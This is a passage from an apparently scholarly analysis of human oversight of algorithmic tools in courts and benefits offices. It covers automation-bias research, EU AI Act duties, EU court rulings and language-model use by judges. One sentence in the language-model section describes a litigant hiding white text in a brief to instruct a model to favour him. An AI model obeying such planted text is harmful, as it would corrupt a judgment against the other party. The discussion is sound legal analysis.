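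The staff also had an easier task than a judge who doubts a working tool, because they could still use the county's database to look up the facts that the fault had removed from the calculation. De-Arteaga and colleagues show that people can notice when a tool has lost part of its data. Their comparison doesn't show whether the same people could improve on the tool when its data are correct.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) come closer to answering that question. They studied 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations, using the random assignment of cases to deal with selective labels. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some of the judges did better than the algorithm and others did worse. The researchers then collected facts from the case files that the algorithm had not used, to find out what the better judges were noticing.

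The better judges were much less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people who lived in another state, although this is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or offend. Both groups had information the algorithm lacked, but it helped only the judges who used the right parts of it. With 62 judges, the finding is suggestive at best. If it holds up, an average for a whole courthouse hides the most important difference, because judges who improve on the algorithm's results and judges who worsen them can cancel each other out.

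### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because the people in them had different information. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants saw the five facts the tool used, plus the defendant's race and sex. Race and sex were the only information they could add to the tool's prediction, and courts don't want anyone to use them, so participants had little chance of making a good override. The hotline staff in Allegheny County could draw on the call and a database with hundreds of entries about the family. The experiment therefore shows that people mostly can't improve a prediction by looking at the same facts again, but it is weak evidence about judges who have information the tool lacks, such as news of a hospital stay.

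The mistakes also differed. If the tool has counted another man's conviction, somebody can find the error before the decision, but if it correctly gives a man a 30 per cent risk and he then fails to appear, there was no mistake to find. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a similar line between diagnosis, where a person could in principle know the answer, and prediction, where some uncertainty always remains. They observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, for example by doctors and pilots, while most research on people who distrust algorithms concerns prediction. That may be why the aviation studies led lawyers to expect judges to follow the scores, and studies of courts then found judges who ignored them.

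This also affects the overseer's dilemma, which depends on the claim that overseers can't reliably tell which outputs are wrong. That claim seems too strong when the errors come from missing or false data, at least if the overseer has another source to check. The experiments support it for predictions from correct data, though the better judges in Angelova and her co-authors' study may be an exception.

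Experience could also explain some of the difference. The hotline staff had learned to screen calls before the tool arrived, so they knew how to read a family's record without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. They also suspect that showing staff only a number helped. Staff who saw a list of the facts behind the score might have trusted the list and not opened the records, making it harder to catch a fault that turned real entries into zeros. But the list might also have exposed the fault much sooner.

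Workload probably matters, but these studies provide little evidence of how much. Earlier research links time pressure to greater reliance on a system, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff they studied benefited from having time to look at the data. The Dane County trial varied whether the judge got a printout, but not the number of hearings in a morning. If a court doubled its hearings after buying the tool, it could not assume that its judge would still reject nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

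Finally, participants in experiments have a simpler job than judges. Green and Chen paid a bonus of up to two dollars for accurate predictions, so their participants had no reason to do anything but predict. A sentencing judge also considers what punishment the crime deserves, and an elected judge may think about the next campaign. When a judge departs from a risk score, researchers often can't tell whether she misjudged the risk or judged it correctly but gave more weight to something else. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem. Bail is easier to study than sentencing because some states tell judges to consider little besides the risk of flight or a new offence, and most of the studies that find clear mistakes by judges are about bail.

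## How courts and legislators define human involvement, 2021 to 2026

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, three years after the Commission proposed it. Green's discouraging review of the research had appeared two years earlier, but legislators kept human oversight as a general requirement for high-risk systems. They did specify in more detail what an overseer must be able to do. Meanwhile, the EU's highest court was interpreting the older rule in data protection law, which applies only if no human takes a real part in the decision.

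### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk systems by purpose. It covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a particular case. It also covers systems that public agencies use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The list includes systems that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, as shown in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

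An agency can't take a system off the list by putting a human in charge of it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, explains that human involvement doesn't affect the classification because it doesn't change what a system is for.

The software must also be an AI system, which under the Act means that it infers from its input how to generate its output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that not every automated decision-making system does this. A benefits program that compares a claimant's income with the legal limit only applies rules that programmers wrote, so it probably falls outside the Act, even if it makes as many mistakes as Colorado's system did. The hypothetical bail tool is a borderline case because its developers derived the points from past cases, but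 the court's computer only adds them up.

The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of how to classify court software.

| What the system does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts judgments, including decisions in small claims | High-risk |
| Finds precedents that fit the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt as procedural or preparatory |
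| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts it doesn't address | Exempt as improving finished human work |
| Transcribes hearings, or assigns cases by workload | Not on the list |
| Builds a timeline of events from the evidence | Not on the list |

Developers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt from the high-risk duties, and then register it in an EU database. According to the law firm William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, a system that profiles people is never exempt. A bail score profiles people because it evaluates a person's likely conduct from his data. So if the tool counts as AI, its developer can't avoid the high-risk duties by calling it preparatory.

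A small change in what a system does can alter its classification. A system that sorts claims by type loses its exemption if it also recommends which claims the court should admit on substantive grounds, even if staff review the recommendations.

Leaving the timeline system off the list is harder to justify. The Commission reasons that the system organises the evidence without evaluating it or drawing conclusions. But the system has to select events, and if it leaves out the burglary defendant's hospital stay, a judge who relies on the timeline may never look for it.

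Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, make a similar criticism of the exemptions. They argue that the criteria do not account for people relying too heavily on a system that is only meant to support them. The Act's provision on automation bias does not cover exempted systems, because it applies only to high-risk ones.

The Act doesn't expressly prohibit a machine judge. According to its preamble, which is not binding, AI may support judges but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". The passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61* refers to the risks of bias, error and opacity and to the right to a fair trial. A country that wanted software to decide small claims by itself would have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, satisfy Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and deal with any constitutional rules about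 judges.

### Duties for developers and for courts

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for faults, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias. This list comes from the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, and is much the same as the one in the 2021 proposal.

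Most of this list addresses the danger that the overseer will simply follow the system. Understanding the system's limits and interpreting its output might also help her override the right decisions, but the article doesn't require anyone to check whether she does. An official who knows about automation bias and can easily reverse refusals may still reverse the wrong ones.

For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, the article also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This check might have prevented the wrongful arrest in Detroit. However, EU or national law can lift the requirement if it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of harm.

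Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, a court or agency that uses the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the developer's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. If a system listed in Annex III helps to make decisions about people, the court or agency must tell them it is being used.

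The 2018 guidelines on Article 22 had already called for authority and competence, so Article 26 mainly adds training and support. A judge with forty hearings in a morning could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the files. But under Article 26, its duties don't affect an organisation's freedom to organise its own resources. The court could reply that this lets it decide how many hearings to schedule, and nobody yet knows which argument would succeed.

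Another article of the Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most of the high-risk systems on the list, and to describe how they will carry out human oversight. This assessment resembles the written justification in Green's proposal for institutional oversight, but the Act doesn't require the evidence or democratic approval that he also wanted.

### The delay to December 2027

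Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July, three days after publication, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for Annex III systems, including systems used in courts, benefits and asylum decisions, now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

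The delay came about partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A developer who follows an official standard can presume that its system complies with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has since updated, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, so developers still lack an official standard for the oversight that Article 14 requires.

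Systems already in use may have longer to comply. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, the original Act required older high-risk systems for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Omnibus clarified which systems qualify for the grace period. A court might therefore use an old risk tool for years before Articles 14 and 26 apply, although data protection law applies in the meantime.

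### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her data and score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, as Northpointe had done with Loomis. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

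In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a person's score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with poor scores.

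The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If it had found that only the lender made a decision, the woman could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not have explained a formula it had never seen. The Court also settled an old debate by holding that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the people affected do not invoke it.

Laux and Ruschemeier infer that a decision can count as automated even when the person responsible has real power to change it. They therefore argue that complying with the AI Act's oversight rules doesn't guarantee compliance with Article 22. A bank might train its staff, warn them about automation bias and give them an override, and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score.

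The ruling concerned private contracts, and a separate directive governs data protection in criminal justice. But that directive also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so we can try the Court's test on the bail case. The burglary defendant's score puts him in the "high risk" band. If judges in his court detain almost everyone in that band, the score looks much like SCHUFA's. Under the test, the score would then count as the decision, even though a judge signs every order.

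By contrast, it would be hard to argue that the Dane County judge drew strongly on the recommendations for cash bail, because the judge rejected nearly half of them. But a judge who often agrees with recommendations doesn't necessarily draw strongly on them. A court whose judges detain 95 per cent of the "high risk" group might answer that they would have detained 90 per cent without the score. The court would need cases that judges had decided without the score to support that answer.

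It is also unclear what happens when one judge behaves differently from her colleagues. Suppose she asks the burglary defendant about the hospital, considers his answer and detains him for a reason unrelated to the score. She has made a real decision, even if most of her colleagues follow the label. The Court of Justice didn't have to address this, because the German court had described how lenders generally used the scores.

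The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* had also limited the weight of a score, but it accepted the trial judge's account of how he had used it. The *SCHUFA* test protects better against rubber-stamping because it depends on how people use a score in practice. But it doesn't protect anyone from bad overrides, because a court could escape Article 22 by having its judges depart from the score more often, whether or not they chose the right cases.

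If the score does count as an automated decision, a public authority needs a law that permits such decisions and sets out safeguards. If those safeguards include human intervention, the person who intervenes has the same difficulty telling a wrong score from a right one.

### The return of transparency

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment suggested that she couldn't afford it. She asked the company that made the assessment for meaningful information about the logic behind it, and the company invoked trade secrecy.

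The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The company could not just send her a complicated formula, because she had to be able to understand the explanation and use it to challenge the decision. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2018.

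The ruling largely supports the scholars who had argued that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, though the Court based the right on the duty to provide "meaningful information" and used the recital only as support. The right does not extend to the source code. A company that claims some of the information is a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Loomis had no such procedure for finding out how much his twelve arrests had counted.

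An explanation can also help the overseer. If it leads the burglary defendant's lawyer to produce the hospital record, the judge has a specific reason to depart from this score but not from others. Transparency therefore addresses the hardest part of the dilemma, telling wrong outputs from right ones, but only if someone has the time and help to use the explanation.

The right that the Court interpreted applies only to automated decisions. Article 86 of the final AI Act adds a right to an explanation, absent from the 2021 proposal, that applies even if a human made the decision. Article 86 covers most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. If an organisation relies on such a system's output for a decision that significantly harms someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Because the right depends on the system being high-risk,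 it will probably have little effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply.

Some people still have neither right. If benefits software follows fixed rules and an official really decides each claim, the software is probably not an AI system and the decision isn't automated. A claimant who wants to know how the software miscounted her insurance payment then has to rely on her country's ordinary rules about giving reasons.

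### Proposals for Article 22, and the British alternative

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The three existing grounds would remain, but a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal was part of a bill on data law, separate from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act and took effect in July 2026.

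The proposal would matter more to lenders than to benefits offices, which would still need a law authorising automated decisions. It would remove the argument that a bank does not need to automate decisions its staff could make.

The UK went further in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't fully define the phrase, but anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

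The British Act puts into statute a test for human involvement that European readers had to find in guidelines and court rulings. But failing the test has milder consequences under the Act, which drops the general prohibition on significant automated decisions and keeps stricter conditions mainly for those that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant automated decisions, an organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention.

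The claimant whose insurance payment the software mistook for a monthly wage would be treated differently in the EU and the UK. An EU office can let software refuse her claim only if a law permits it. In the UK, software can generally refuse her claim before an official sees it if the office offers the safeguards, though a disability claim would usually involve health data and face the stricter conditions. A British official might therefore see her file only if she complains. This reduces the number of cases that officials rubber-stamp, and a complaint gives the official something specific to check, but no human judges the claim of someone who doesn't complain.

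### American laws on human review

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22, but some states have begun to require a human for certain decisions. A 2025 Virginia law on AI tools in criminal justice requires a human, either the judge or another responsible official, to make every decision about matters such as pre-trial detention, sentencing and parole. Defendants can challenge a tool's recommendation in any way the law otherwise permits.

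The Virginia law prohibits automated judges more clearly than the EU's recital does, but it changes much less about decision support. A judge can comply with it while adopting every recommendation or overriding recommendations at random.

California's privacy agency adopted a more demanding definition in 2025, in rules for businesses. For human involvement to count, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The second condition matters most because it concerns what the person does, not only what she is allowed to do. An official who never opens the bank statements would fail it. The rules don't cover courts or public agencies, but a legislature could apply the same definition to them.

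Colorado's AI law of 2024, as originally passed, relied on review after the decision. It covered important decisions in areas such as employment, lending and essential government services, and let people appeal unfavourable ones, with human review if technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law's start date in 2025. As with the British safeguards, an appeal happens only if the affected person starts it, and Huq's arithmetic about undeserving appeals applies directly.

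### Can a law require awareness?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find it odd that the article names only one, since people can also distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. They suggest legislators may have considered wrongly overriding an algorithm less serious than wrongly accepting its output, because an override at least leaves the human in control.

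That choice could affect how developers design their products. A company that fears a fine for encouraging automation bias has a reason to fill the screen with warnings. If the warnings make an official doubt every output equally, she will correct more wrong refusals but also overturn more correct ones. Those mistakes will harm the agency and the claimants.

Another problem is that the duty falls only on developers, when the court or agency using the system should bear at least part of it. Developers control the screen and the manual, but automation bias also depends on workload, fatigue and office culture, which the court or agency controls. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "training" and "support" in Article 26 should therefore include measures against automation bias. This reading is sensible, though Article 26 doesn't mention the bias.

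Developers may try to comply with Article 14 by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual, but Laux and Ruschemeier think this would not be enough, because the article requires oversight to be effective. If they are right, someone has to be able to show when oversight was ineffective, which raises several problems of proof.

An official who followed a bad recommendation may still have been aware that people tend to do this. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest treating automation bias itself as evidence that the measures failed. But a single decision rarely reveals a bias. An official who confirmed one wrongful refusal may have trusted the software too much, or may have read the file carefully and misunderstood it. Researchers detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, which Laux and Ruschemeier expect to be too slow and expensive for most lawsuits.

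They conclude that expert testimony is the most practical evidence for now. A psychologist could examine the training materials, the screen and the time stamps in the log. If an official opened a file at 10.02 and confirmed the refusal at 10.03, the expert could testify that nobody can check six months of bank statements in a minute. Koulu feared that the log would serve as an alibi, but it could then count against the office. It would show that the official paid too little attention, but not necessarily that the official trusted the software.

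Another problem is deciding what the unbiased result would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose developer considers it fair if women's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of men's. If it invites four of ten men and three of ten women to an interview, the ratio is 75 per cent and the system fails the developer's test. The employer's overseer might still reasonably conclude that the selection was fair, and a court applying discrimination law might agree with either of them. They argue that the problem is worse in court decisions because only another legal procedure can establish whether a judgment was correct.

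This is true of the decision as a whole, but some of the facts behind it can be checked. No outside standard settles whether a 30 per cent risk justifies detention. But a hospital record can show where the defendant was on the day of the hearing, and a bank statement can show that a payment came only once. If officials repeatedly confirm refusals that contain factual mistakes like these, a court can find that the oversight failed without needing a theory of correct judgment.

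Laux and Ruschemeier would like the missing technical standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that developers have to keep up with it. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement might be the best method, but doubt that regulators will want to require such costly testing for every high-risk system.

### Conditions for real oversight

The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight in its 2025 paper, which draws on research by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs the power to intervene, access to relevant information, the freedom to use that power, and intentions that fit the role. The paper offers no legal interpretation, so an agency doesn't break the law merely by failing one of the conditions. The conditions are still useful for assessing the legal rules, which mostly concern the first two and the overseer's formal authority.

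Formal authority to override an algorithm can be hard to use in practice, as it was in Poland's employment offices. Between 2014 and 2019, the offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups for different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Article 26's requirement of authority should forbid such instructions, but a manager can discourage overrides without putting anything in writing.

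The condition about intentions is the hardest to turn into law. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices and could have stopped wrong ones, but their managers set targets for how many notices they issued. The EDPS also describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair system's, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An overseer may therefore fail to correct an error because she wants the result the system produced.

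The EDPS proposes regular outside audits to find out how people use a system. One audit found that Spanish police followed a domestic violence tool in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS accepts that this figure may reflect justified trust. It suggests that auditors also consider whether staff should record their own view before seeing the output. Where two people review a case, they can work separately so that the first opinion doesn't influence the second.

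The European Data Protection Supervisor's most promising example comes from airport security. Software inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures of real luggage and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The Supervisor recommends such exercises to keep overseers attentive. A benefits office could also use them to measure how well its officials decide when to override an algorithm.

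Suppose the office slips 200 fictional refusals into an official's queue over several months, 40 of them wrong. She overrides 10 of the 40 wrong refusals (25 per cent) and 8 of the 160 correct ones (5 per cent), so she is five times as likely to override a wrong refusal as a correct one. If the real system is right 80 per cent of the time, the break-even ratio is 4, so her review reduces errors. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, the ratio is 19, so her review adds errors.

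The test would cover only the kinds of mistakes the office thought to include, and an official who recognised the fictional files could give them extra attention. A bail court could not hold a live hearing for an invented defendant, though it could give its judges written cases. Even so, such tests would provide evidence about how officials override the system's output as well as how they follow it, and none of these laws expressly requires such evidence. Under Article 26, the office could assign the official to either system as long as she had the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

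## Language models in judges' work since 2023

Most research on how people follow or override algorithms concerns scores and short recommendations. A language model can give a judge several pages of prose, which she has to check differently.

Suppose the judge in the burglary case asks a model to summarise a 200-page file. The summary is accurate and mentions the two missed hearings, the earlier conviction and the arrest, but it omits the hospital's letter on page 143. A judge who sees a score of five points knows that it leaves out most of the file, and may look for what is missing. A summary seems to cover everything that matters, so she has less reason to open the file, and she can't find the omission without it.

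A draft judgment also supplies the reasons, so the judge no longer tests her decision by writing them herself. If a model has drafted reasons for detention, she only has to decide whether they are acceptable. Where the law allows both detention and release, she would find a competent draft for either result acceptable, so the draft the model produces may settle the case.

The studies of risk scores can't show how often this happens. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document drafting out of their review, and they point out that it is much harder to measure whether an opinion is legally correct than to check whether a defendant came to court. Their account of how judges differ from risk tools doesn't fully apply to language models either. In that account, a risk tool has a few recorded facts, while the judge also notices things like remorse or a gang tattoo. A language model can read the whole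 file, so a judge who works only from paper may know nothing that the model hasn't processed.

### Three kinds of reason for keeping the judge

Many legal scholars who reject machine judges accept machine assistants, provided that a human judge stays in the loop. Their reasons may be technical, legal or psychological.

The technical reason for having a human decision maker is that software breaks, hackers manipulate it, and it can behave unexpectedly. A human should notice when the result makes no sense. For example, a litigant could hide white text in his brief instructing the model to favour him. The judge won't see the text in a printed copy, but she may wonder why the model's draft ignores the other side's best argument, provided she knows what that argument was.

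Legally, a human must decide the case because a judgment is an act of the state, which appoints particular people to judge in its name. If software decided the case, the state would have given its power to something it never appointed. A judge who signs a draft formally meets this requirement, even if she has not read it. Someone must also be legally responsible for the decision, and having the judge bear that responsibility can suit the companies that sell the software.

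People feel more at ease when a human is involved, and may even accept more errors in return for having someone to blame. A court may also choose assistance because it looks like a sensible compromise between full automation, which seems reckless, and no automation, which seems backward. Shoppers similarly tend to pick the medium version of a product when they can also choose a cheap or an expensive one. But they can reasonably assume that the medium version is better than the cheap one, whereas a court can't assume that a judge with a model is better than a judge without one.

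### Six degrees of assistance

The word "assistance" covers very different uses, which we can grade by how much the system contributes to the substance of the decision.

| Use | Example | Contribution to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Managing cases before and after the decision | A chatbot explains how to file a claim | Little or none |
| Organising material during the case | Software transcribes a hearing or retrieves documents | Indirect |
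| Summarising | A model condenses an expert's report | Selects what the judge reads |
| Detecting or predicting | A system flags a witness who may be lying | Adds information the judge didn't have |
| Answering questions about the case | A model assesses whether a manufacturer is liable on these facts | Offers a legal conclusion |
| Drafting | A model writes one judgment, or several to choose from | Offers a result with reasons |

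The grades measure how far a system can affect the result, but not how easily anyone would notice a mistake. Everyone in the courtroom can read a live transcript and correct it immediately. Both parties can read a judgment and look up the cases it quotes. A summary that only the judge sees is harder to check than either, although it comes halfway down the table. The court could make mistakes in the summary much easier to notice by sending it to both sides. The burglary defendant's lawyer would then see that the hospital's letter is missing.

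Courts might want a lie detection system because people are bad at telling whether a witness is lying. For the same reason, a judge can't tell when the system is wrong.

### Is assistance worse than open delegation?

Some scholars argue that using software to assist judges can do more harm than openly letting a machine decide. A busy judge who gets used to good drafts may stop checking them, and the court has then delegated its decisions without admitting it. The court may also buy software it would never have trusted to decide alone, because everyone expects the judge to catch the mistakes.

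Suppose a court would let software decide 1,000 small claims alone only if it got at most 30 wrong. For drafting, the court accepts a model that gets 80 wrong, since a judge will review its work. If the judges correct 20 of those errors and introduce none, 60 wrong judgments remain, twice the 30 allowed when software decides alone. But if the court used the weaker model in both arrangements, the judges' review would reduce the errors from 80 to 60. The argument therefore holds only if the promise of human review leads the court to accept worse software.

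Institutions can deflect criticism of their software by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. Austria's employment service answered critics of its algorithm by calling it a mere second opinion. However, when Michigan's unemployment agency involved human reviewers, a much smaller share of its fraud findings was wrong. Neither example comes from a court. The law can also remove the incentive to buy worse software in the expectation that a human will check its output. The EU's AI Act treats a system that drafts judgments as high-risk whether or not a judge reviews the drafts, although its duties for high-risk systems of this kind don't apply until December 2027.

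Openly delegating decisions to software has another advantage over letting judges sign drafts they haven't read, regardless of error rates. A legislature usually has to pass a law allowing open delegation, and a litigant who knows that software decided his claim can ask for a judge. If a judge signed the draft unread, the litigant has no apparent reason to ask, because he believes a judge has already decided his claim.

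Scholars who worry about this kind of hidden delegation propose dividing the work more clearly. The court would give software whole tasks that don't need a judge, such as sorting files or transcribing hearings, once tests show that it does them well. The judge would do the rest herself. This resembles the division of labour that Zerilli and colleagues suggested for insurance claims, and it works best for the first two rows of the table. In a draft judgment, the model's contribution and the judge's are hard to separate. These scholars would then have either the model or the judge do the whole task, even if that means banning some uses, rather than pretend that the judge is supervising.

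This seems too strict for uses whose mistakes are easy to find. A judge who has written her own opinion could ask a model which of the losing party's arguments she hasn't answered. If the model misses one, she is no worse off than before, unless she relied on it instead of checking for herself. Banning model-written drafts is easier to defend, at least for judges with too little time to read the files. Banks reaches a related conclusion about the AI Act, that overseeing high-risk systems is too big a task for judges in the loop to handle alone.

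### ChatGPT in a Colombian health claim

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Colombian judge used it in a judgment about an autistic boy. The boy's mother, who lived in extreme poverty, wanted his health insurer to waive its charges and pay for travel to his therapy. A municipal judge ruled in her favour, and the insurer appealed. The appeal judge upheld the ruling. He put questions about the case to ChatGPT 3.5 and copied the answers into his judgment. The country's constitutional court, the Corte Constitucional, later reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024).

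The constitutional court examined whether a judge or a machine had decided the appeal, and whether the reasons rested on hallucinations, plausible statements that a language model has invented. In the judgment, the judge first stated his view, identified the constitutional provisions, cited a precedent with the same facts and concluded that the fees kept the boy from getting care. He then announced that he would consult ChatGPT. The court concluded from this sequence that the software had not replaced him, and it found that he had not violated due process. However, it found that he had not fully met his duties of transparency and responsibility, although he had kept the family's personal data out of his questions.

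The order of the paragraphs is weak evidence of the order of events. A judge could ask ChatGPT first, find the answer persuasive, and still put it on the last page. The time stamps on the conversation would have been better evidence. If the answers came too late to affect the result, it isn't clear what they added. Green made the same objection to the risk score in *Loomis*. Daniel Cortés, a citizen who intervened in the Colombian case, wanted the court to strike out the ChatGPT passages because he believed they misstated the law and the precedents.

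The Corte Constitucional ruled that, in future cases, a model may not take over a judge's reasoning when she interprets the facts, weighs the evidence, gives reasons or reaches a decision, because this would violate the right to a "natural judge". Judges may use models for administration and for correcting and summarising texts.

Summarising evidence involves some weighing. A model that condenses four witness statements into a page has to pick the parts that matter, and a judge who reads only that page has let the model do some of the weighing that the court reserved for her. The ruling would be easier to apply if it distinguished between summaries of documents the judge has read and summaries of documents she hasn't.

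The court also ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which runs Colombia's judiciary, to issue guidelines within four months, and urged it to find out which judges had used AI in their decisions. The council sent the ruling to judicial staff nationwide that September in *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024) and adopted guidelines in December. Identifying these judges is a sensible aim, but it depends heavily on their honesty. The judge in Emilio's case came to the court's attention because he had disclosed his use of AI.

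### Two withdrawn American rulings

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases questioned their accuracy. One of the judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey, had issued his decision on 30 June in a securities lawsuit involving the company CorMedix. According to the footnotes in a letter from Senator Grassley, the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court on 22 July, and the court issued an order the next day. The other judge, Henry Wingate in Mississippi, at first refused to explain the errors in his ruling in a civil rights case.

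Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether they had used AI. Both answered that members of their staff had, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*. An intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the CorMedix case, and the decision contained invented quotations. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "drafting assistant". The committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the errors in the two orders, which included misquoted state law, references to people who had nothing to do with the case, and invented quotations from defendants.

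Both judges' offices had a review process, and neither ruling went through it. Neals wrote that his decision was "released in error – human error". Wingate explained that the court had put an early draft on the public record before the usual review, which has several stages according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Both judges had nevertheless signed the rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025). The law ordinarily treats a signature as evidence that a judge has made a decision their own, but in these two cases it didn't even show that anyone had checked the quotations.

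Rules about AI made little difference. Neals already had a policy against generative AI, which the intern broke, while Wingate had no rules about it. Someone in either office could have caught the invented quotations by looking up the cases. Wingate now requires a second person to review each draft independently and printed copies of the cited cases to be attached to the final version. Neals has put his ban in writing and added further levels of review. Printed cases are a good way to check that quotations are real, but they don't help a judge notice a relevant case that the model never mentioned.

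Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* quotes David Kemp, who teaches a course on generative AI at Rutgers Law School and would rather train interns in when to use it than ban it. Training seems more useful than a ban that an intern can quietly ignore, though a trained intern with a deadline can also skip checking the output.

Both judges blamed staff for using the tools. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Grassley replied that a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal, and that judges should meet the same standard. He is right about responsibility, because a judge, not an intern, controls what leaves her office.

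The parties caught these errors because the rulings were public and contained statements they could check. This partly answers the earlier worry that a judge who relies on a bad output has no opponent to expose it. But the parties can only expose errors that appear in the text. If the clerk's tool had overlooked an important document and the ruling had been otherwise accurate, the lawyers might have thought the judge found the document unconvincing. Newspapers are therefore likely to report cases of invented quotations, even if omissions are more common.

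### Comparing models with judges

In 2019, Volokh imagined a blind contest between a program and human judges, and researchers can now run something like it. For *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes, which 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was, which should not have mattered legally, and in whether the lower court's ruling agreed or conflicted with a precedent.

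In Posner and Saran's study, precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment as the judges behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

The experiment doesn't settle whether judges should apply the law as written, which could be a reason to prefer the model, or consider the person in front of them, which could be a reason to keep the judge. It does show that a judge and a model may tend toward different decisions, so a judge who adopts the model's drafts could change the kind of justice her court provides even if no draft contains an error.

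In the original experiment, by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016), the judges' written explanations discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics that had affected their decisions. Critics worry that a machine's explanation may likewise leave out the real reasons for its decision.

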